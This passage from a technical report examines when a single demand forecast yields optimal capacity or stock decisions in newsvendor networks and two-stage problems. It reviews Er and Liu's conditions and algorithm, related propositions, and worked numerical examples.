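In their counterexample, a firm serves two classes of customer. Demand is equally likely to be (3, 0), meaning 3 units from the first class and none from the second, or (0, 3). Each class has its own dedicated resource, and a flexible resource can serve either class. A flexible unit costs 6. One dedicated unit of each kind costs 9 in total, and each costs less than 6. Unserved demand costs 30 per unit in the first class and 32 in the second.

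Three flexible units cover demand in either case and cost 18. Covering both cases with dedicated units takes three of each and costs 27, so the flexible units are the best purchase. But a planner who is certain of any one pair of demand numbers buys no flexible units, because a dedicated unit serves each customer more cheaply.

| Basis of the purchase | Flexible units | Dedicated units | Expected cost |
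|---|---|---|---|
| Both possible outcomes | 3 | 0 and 0 | 18 |
| Best point forecast, (3, 3) | 0 | 3 and 3 | 27 |
| Mean forecast, (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 60 |

The best point forecast costs 27, which is 50% more than the optimum of 18. No amount of data or training would close this gap, because it comes from reducing the uncertainty to one pair of numbers. Schutte and colleagues rank the best decision ahead of the best point forecast and the mean, and here the three costs all differ.

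### Which networks always have a suitable forecast

Let wⱼᵢ be the cost of serving one unit of class i with resource j, which is the price cⱼ multiplied by the amount of the resource that the unit uses. Er and Liu prove that a decision-corrected forecast exists for every demand distribution if and only if every resource j that the firm would buy under some pattern of demand can serve a class i for which

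wⱼᵢ = minₗ wₗᵢ ≤ pᵢ.

The minimum runs over all resources l that can serve class i. In words, every resource that is ever worth buying must be the cheapest option for at least one class it serves, at a cost no higher than the penalty for leaving that class unserved.

If the condition holds, a suitable forecast is easy to construct from the best purchase. The forecast assigns each purchased resource a class for which it is the cheapest option, with just enough demand to use it up. A planner certain of this demand would buy the same amounts. If two resources tie as the cheapest for a class, the best purchase is one of several that look equally good, and the firm needs a rule for choosing among them.

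If the condition fails, the firm would sometimes buy a resource that is never the cheapest for any class. Such a resource is worth having only as a buffer against uncertainty, as in the counterexample. The condition also limits how many different resources the firm would ever buy. Without ties, each class has only one cheapest resource, so if a network has two classes and the firm would at times buy each of three resources, sometimes no forecast is suitable.

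A small change in prices can make a point forecast sufficient again. Suppose the unit dedicated to the first class costs 7 and the one dedicated to the second costs 4, with the flexible unit still at 6. Three flexible units are still the best purchase, and a planner certain of the demand (3, 0) would now buy them, because the flexible unit is the cheapest way to serve the first class.

### Testing one demand distribution

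A network that fails the general condition may still have a suitable forecast for the distribution a firm actually faces, particularly if the purchase has to last for several hours. Er and Liu give an exact test. Suppose the purchase lasts T hours and cⱼ is the cost per hour, so that a unit costs T·cⱼ in total. Divide this cost among the hours, and call the part that falls in hour t its price in that hour, yₜⱼ ≥ 0. A suitable forecast exists if and only if there are prices that meet two requirements:

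- The prices of each resource add up to at most T·cⱼ over the day, and to exactly that amount for every resource in the best purchase.
- Whenever a resource has a positive price, it is the cheapest way to serve some class at that hour's prices, at a cost no higher than the class's penalty.

The counterexample has only one hour. The flexible unit must have a price of 6, while a dedicated unit's price can't exceed its cost, which is less than 6. The flexible unit is therefore never the cheapest, and the test fails.

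Now suppose the firm buys for two hours, and in each hour demand is independently (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability. Three flexible units are still the best purchase. Suppose the flexible unit has a price of 6 in both hours, the unit dedicated to the first class has a price of 6 in the first hour and 0 in the second, and the other dedicated unit has the reverse. Each dedicated unit costs more than 3 an hour, so its total price of 6 is within its cost for two hours, and both requirements hold. The corresponding forecast is (3, 0) in the first hour and (0, 3) in the second. Demand follows this pattern on only one day in four, but a planner certain of it would buy three flexible units. A forecast that varies between hours can thus lead to the best purchase even though it leaves out the uncertainty within each hour.

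The forecast has to vary, because no constant forecast would lead the firm to buy the flexible units, even if it knew for certain that demand would be (3, 0) and then (0, 3). The result of the test depends only on which resources the best purchase includes, not on their amounts. If a suitable forecast exists for one set of resources, one also exists for every subset.

Er and Liu's algorithm first finds the best purchase for the past days by sample average approximation, then checks the general condition. If the condition fails, the algorithm uses a mixed-integer program to search for suitable hourly prices. If there are none, it reports that no forecast exists. Otherwise, for each resource with a positive price in a given hour, it picks a class that the resource serves most cheaply and forecasts enough demand to use the resource up. When a suitable forecast exists and demand is bounded, the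 algorithm's forecasts converge to the set of correct ones as the number of observed days grows.

The first step already finds the best purchase for past demand, so the forecast is useful only if the distribution of demand is changing. A firm can compute a corrected profile for each day of the week, fit a time-series model to these profiles and put the model's prediction for the next day into the optimiser. The convergence result doesn't cover this extrapolation, so the predicted profile may not be the right one for the new day.

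Many price profiles may be correct for the same past data. A time-series model will probably predict a smooth profile better than one that jumps sharply between hours, so Er and Liu choose the correct profile whose prices change least from one hour to the next.

### When each resource serves one class

If a resource serves only one class and no other resource serves that class more cheaply, the firm can set that resource's capacity separately from the rest of the network, and the forecast is a quantile again. Its level is 1 − w/p, where w is the cost of serving one unit. The quantile comes from the distribution pooled over all hours, because the firm has to keep the same capacity throughout the day.

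Suppose demand is uniform between 0 and 100 in half of the hours and between 0 and 200 in the other half, with c = 1 and p = 10. The 0.9 quantiles are 90 and 180, but the best capacity is 160, the 0.9 quantile of the pooled demand. Ordering 160 was a mistake in the earlier market-day example because it ignored the calendar, but it is the best choice here because the firm can't change its capacity between hours. A planner who used the hourly means of 50 and 100 would buy 100 units, which would raise the expected cost of shortages and unused capacity from 105 to 150 an hour.

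### Quantiles do not add up

When several classes share one resource, it is generally wrong to forecast the right quantile for each class and buy the sum. Suppose two classes have independent, normally distributed demands with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, and the critical ratio is 0.9 for both. Each 0.9 quantile is 138.45, so the sum is 276.9. Total demand has a mean of 200, but its standard deviation is only 42.4, because a busy day for one class often coincides with a quiet day for the other. The 0.9 quantile of total demand is therefore 254.4.

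A firm that bought 276.9 units would cover total demand on 96.5% of days instead of 90%. With b = 9 and h = 1, its expected cost would be 82.8, about 11% above the minimum of 74.5 but below the 105.3 expected with two separate resources.

The best shared capacity also depends on how the demands move together, which separate forecasts can't show. The table assumes that the two demands are jointly normal.

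| Correlation between the two demands | 0.9 quantile of the total |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 238.4 |
| 0 | 254.4 |
| 0.5 | 266.6 |
| 1 | 276.9 |

Sharing also does not always reduce the amount to buy. At a critical ratio of 0.3, the two separate quantiles add up to 168.5, while the 0.3 quantile of the total is 177.8. Er and Liu give an example with skewed demand and a critical ratio of 0.5, in which the separate quantiles add up to 0.413 and the best shared capacity is 0.467.

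If both classes have the same penalty, the firm can add up the two demands for each past day and run quantile regression on the totals at the critical ratio. The method then works as it does for a single product. If the first class has the higher penalty, the firm serves it first, and the best capacity Q satisfies

p₂·P(d₁ + d₂ ≥ Q) + (p₁ − p₂)·P(d₁ ≥ Q) = c.

The last unit prevents a loss of at least p₂ whenever total demand reaches Q, and a further p₁ − p₂ when demand from the first class alone reaches Q. The best Q therefore depends on both total demand and first-class demand, so no quantile level known in advance gives Q for every distribution. In another example, both demands are uniform between 0 and 1, c = 1, and the penalties are 4 and 2. The separate quantiles are 0.75 and 0.5, which sum to 1.25, but the best shared capacity is 1.

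A suitable forecast for each class still exists in all these cases, because a single resource is the cheapest option for every class it serves. With equal penalties, any two forecasts that add up to the best capacity will work. This shared capacity differs from the fixed limit on several products discussed earlier, where the firm had to divide the stock before it knew demand and correlations didn't matter.

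### Demand over a lead time

The same arithmetic applies to demand on successive days. Many firms reorder a product when its stock falls to a set level. That stock has to last through the lead time, the days until the new order arrives. Suppose the lead time is four days, daily demand is independent and normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, and the firm wants to cover lead-time demand with probability 0.9. Adding up the four daily 0.9 quantiles gives 553.8 units. But total demand over four days has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 60, so the correct level is 476.9. At the higher level, the firm would cover demand 99.5% of the time and hold 77 more units than its target requires.

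Demand is rarely independent from day to day. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5, and it halves with each further day, the correct level rises to 510.4. If demand is independent but the lead time is either three or five days with equal probability, the level is 556.5. A forecaster who has only a quantile for each day can't tell these cases apart.

Forecasting the total directly is simpler. The firm adds up the demand that fell within each past lead time and fits a quantile regression to those sums, which already reflect correlation and late deliveries. This leaves less data, since a year contains only 91 separate four-day periods. Overlapping periods give more observations, but two that start a day apart share three days of demand.

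### A test with simulated hospital demand

Er and Liu tested their method on a network with six classes of patient and seven resources, which the firm buys for a whole day. Four classes follow average hourly arrivals at an Iowa emergency department in 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2017, and the other two are invented and peak around noon. The researchers multiplied the rates by ten and drew random arrivals around them, with each day of the week 10% busier than the day before. They trained on up to 20 such weeks, and the task was to buy resources for the following Monday. The network extends the one in the counterexample, so it fails the general condition. Suitable forecasts could still exist because each forecast covers 24 hours.

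They compared the corrected forecast with three alternatives. The mean plug-in method predicts average arrivals for each hour with a time-series model and treats them as certain. Stationary sample average approximation (SAA) pools all training days, regardless of the day of the week. Nonstationary SAA simulates 500 days around the time-series forecast used by the mean plug-in method and chooses the best purchase for those days.

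| Alternative | Cost saving from the corrected forecast, with 20 weeks of data |
|---|---|
| Mean plug-in | 62.5% |
| Stationary SAA | 45.8% |
| Nonstationary SAA | 31.1% |

The mean plug-in method led to buying almost none of the flexible resource that serves the last two classes, as the counterexample would suggest. It also included no safety margin, which matters because a unit of capacity costs about 2 to 3 an hour and a lost patient costs 120 to 175. The best quantile level in the simplest parts of the network is therefore nearly 0.99.

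The comparison with the two SAA methods is less convincing. The test Monday is 95% busier than the first training day and busier than any day in the training data, so a method that pools past days was bound to buy too little. Nonstationary SAA assumes the type of randomness that the researchers used to generate the arrivals. Its remaining disadvantage probably comes from its time-series model, a type that tends to pull forecasts towards the average. A model that captured the trend might remove much of that disadvantage.

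Er and Liu also report that stationary SAA leads to smaller purchases and higher costs than the corrected forecast for two resources that each serve a single class. This is hard to reconcile with the method as described. For these resources, the corrected forecast is the quantile of all the training hours pooled, and minimising cost over the same hours, as stationary SAA does, gives the same quantile. The two methods should therefore lead to equal purchases, so some of the 45.8% seems to come from a difference in implementation.

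Finally, the researchers drew arrivals independently for every class and hour. The test therefore leaves out the difficulty of estimating correlated demand, which was a main reason for wanting a point forecast.

### A proposition that seems to contradict the counterexample

Cristian and colleagues state in their Proposition 4 that a single point forecast is enough for a class of two-stage problems they call loss-type. Let Z(q, d) be the total cost of buying q, seeing demand d and then assigning the resources as well as possible. A problem is loss-type if Z(q, q) = 0 for every allowed purchase q. As in their Proposition 1, the forecaster reports the best purchase as the demand forecast, and a planner certain of that demand buys it.

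The counterexample doesn't meet this condition. Its purchases have three components and its demand has two, so Z(q, q) isn't defined. Purchases also cost money, so the cost isn't zero even when a purchase matches demand exactly. Only the first problem is serious, because the proof only needs the best purchase to be one a planner would choose if certain of some demand. The ordinary newsvendor problem meets this requirement despite its purchase costs, since a seller who pays c for each unit and is certain of demand q still buys q as long as c is below p. The counterexample doesn't meet it, because there is no demand for which a planner certain of it would buy three flexible units.

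The paper's main example, a cross-fulfilment newsvendor, also fails the condition as written. A firm stocks several warehouses, sees the demand from several clients, and then ships from any warehouse to any client at a cost that depends on the pair. Each unit stocked costs c, so Z(q, q) is at least c times the total stock, which is above zero unless c is zero or the firm stocks nothing.

A point forecast can be enough even when the condition doesn't hold. Suppose each warehouse is next to one client and supplies it for free, and a missed sale costs more than a unit of stock. A planner who treated a forecast as certain would then stock exactly the forecast amount in each warehouse, so using the best stock levels as the forecast would lead the planner to choose them.

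A central depot would change this. Suppose a unit of stock costs 5 anywhere and a missed sale costs 30. Each of two local warehouses ships a unit to its own client for free and to the other for 10, while the depot ships a unit to either client for 1. Demand is again (3, 0) or (0, 3). Stocking three units at the depot costs 18 including shipping. A planner certain of demand would use only the local warehouses, where serving a client costs 5 per unit instead of 6, but any such plan has an expected cost of at least 30. Whether a point forecast is enough depends on where the warehouses and clients are, which is not part of the proposition.

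Cristian and colleagues tested end-to-end learning on the cross-fulfilment problem. The table shows the average cost on test data, with the time for one pass through the training data in brackets.

| Locations | Predict-then-optimize | ProjectNet | OptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.58 | 2.94 (27 s) | 2.93 (60 s) |
| 40 | 9.95 | 3.54 (89 s) | 3.52 (1,200 s) |

Both end-to-end methods cut the cost by more than 60%, and ProjectNet was much faster than OptNet on the larger problem. But these results don't show whether a point forecast is enough, because the features determine demand exactly, as in the researchers' test with 50 and 100 products. For two-stage problems, the researchers also train the model to output stock levels without first forecasting demand.

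### One scenario instead of a distribution

*Forecasting Outside the Box*, by Homem-de-Mello and his co-authors, proves a more general result for problems in which the firm can still react once it knows the outcome. Demand may be uncertain, but the unit costs of the corrective action must be known in advance. Under one main condition, there is always a single scenario that leads to the best first decision, whatever the distribution.

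The condition is that corrective action can repair any mismatch between the first decision and the outcome at a finite cost. In the newsvendor problem, a shortage costs b per unit to repair and a surplus costs h. The theorem's scenario is the one in which the best decision needs no repair, which for the newsvendor is demand equal to q\*. The cost has a kink there, since ordering one more unit would raise it by h and ordering one fewer would raise it by b. A planner certain of that demand would therefore order q\*.

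A newsvendor network doesn't meet this condition, because the firm can't assign more work to a resource than it bought, at any price. Er and Liu note that the theorem therefore doesn't cover their counterexample. But even if the firm could exceed any limit by paying a very high price, so that the theorem applied, the result would not be a demand forecast. The theorem's formula would give a scenario in which no customers come and three flexible units are out of action. A planner certain of this scenario would indeed buy three flexible units, but only because the scenario changes the number of units out of action, which the firm knows to be zero.

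Homem-de-Mello and his co-authors warn that their scenario may be statistically impossible and may not preserve the relationships between the uncertain quantities. They also discuss simple examples by Wallace (2000) in which no single scenario gives the right decision, and explain that their theorem does not cover them.

Since the scenario depends on the best decision, the theorem is mainly useful for justifying a search for a forecasting function. If some function of the features gives a suitable forecast every day, it makes sense to look for the best one in a flexible family. The researchers do this with the two-level training from *Application-Driven Learning* (2021), the work on electricity reserves mentioned earlier. They report good results compared with existing methods on two simulated inventory problems and on real data from a bike-sharing service.

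### Uncertain costs and uncertain limits

Liu sorts two-stage problems by whether the uncertain number is a cost or a limit, such as demand, and, if it is a cost, by whether it applies to the first decision or the later corrective action.

| Uncertain quantity | Cost applies to | Is the mean enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | First decision | Yes |
| Limit | First decision | No |
| Cost | Corrective action | No |
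| Limit | Corrective action | No |

In the first case, the linear one from the start of the report, only the mean matters. But if a limit is uncertain, a plan that respects the average limit may break the actual one on many days. If unmet demand also has a cost, that cost is a convex function of demand, so its average is generally higher than the cost at average demand. The newsvendor problem and newsvendor networks have this form.

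Uncertainty about the costs of later actions causes the same difficulty as flexible resources. Suppose a firm needs one unit from either of two suppliers and must pay 2 in advance to approve each supplier it may use. The two prices are independent, and each will turn out to be 5 or 15 with equal probability. With one approved supplier, the expected cost is 2 + 10 = 12. With two, the firm can take the lower price, which averages 7.5, so the expected cost is 4 + 7.5 = 11.5. But a planner who treated any point forecast of the prices as certain would approve only one supplier, so no point forecast leads to the best decision.

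Every linear program has an equivalent dual problem in which the limits become costs. Liu explains why a firm still cannot use the dual to turn uncertain demand into the easy first case. The dual's solution is a set of shadow prices that depend on which demand occurs, and averaging demand first ignores that dependence.

### Choosing the price as well

A seller who sets the selling price as well as the stock level needs more than one statistic of demand, even with a single product and no flexible resources. Suppose the seller buys units at k and sells them at a price r, demand depends on r, and leftover units are worthless. For any given price this is a newsvendor problem with b = r − k and h = k, so the best order is the demand quantile at level 1 − k/r. To compare prices, the seller also needs the expected profit at each one. With the best order, it simplifies to

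r × (mean demand) − k × (superquantile of demand).

The superquantile, also called conditional value at risk, is the average demand in cases where demand exceeds the quantile. The seller needs the mean and the superquantile to choose the price, and the quantile to choose the order.

In this example k = 4 and the seller can charge 8 or 10.

| Price | Demand | Mean | Best order (quantile) | Superquantile | Expected profit |
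|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Uniform, 40 to 80 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 200 |
| 10 | Uniform, 0 to 100 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 180 |

The best price is 8. A seller who treated mean demand as certain would expect profits of 240 at a price of 8 and 300 at a price of 10. One who treated the quantiles as certain would expect 240 and 360. Both would choose 10, because they ignore how much less predictable demand is at the higher price. Forecasts of 60 at a price of 8 and anything below 40 at a price of 10 would lead to the right price and order quantity, but the forecaster would have to solve the whole problem to find them.

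The seller can estimate all three statistics from data. Least squares estimates the mean, with the price as one of the features, and quantile regression estimates the quantile. The seller then gets the superquantile by dividing the average shortage above the fitted quantile by k/r and adding the result to the quantile. At a price of 8 the average shortage is 5 units, so the superquantile is 60 + 5/0.5 = 70. The quantile level changes with the price, so the seller needs a separate quantile regression for each price considered. If the seller used to charge more when demand was strong, the models will underestimate how much high prices reduce sales.
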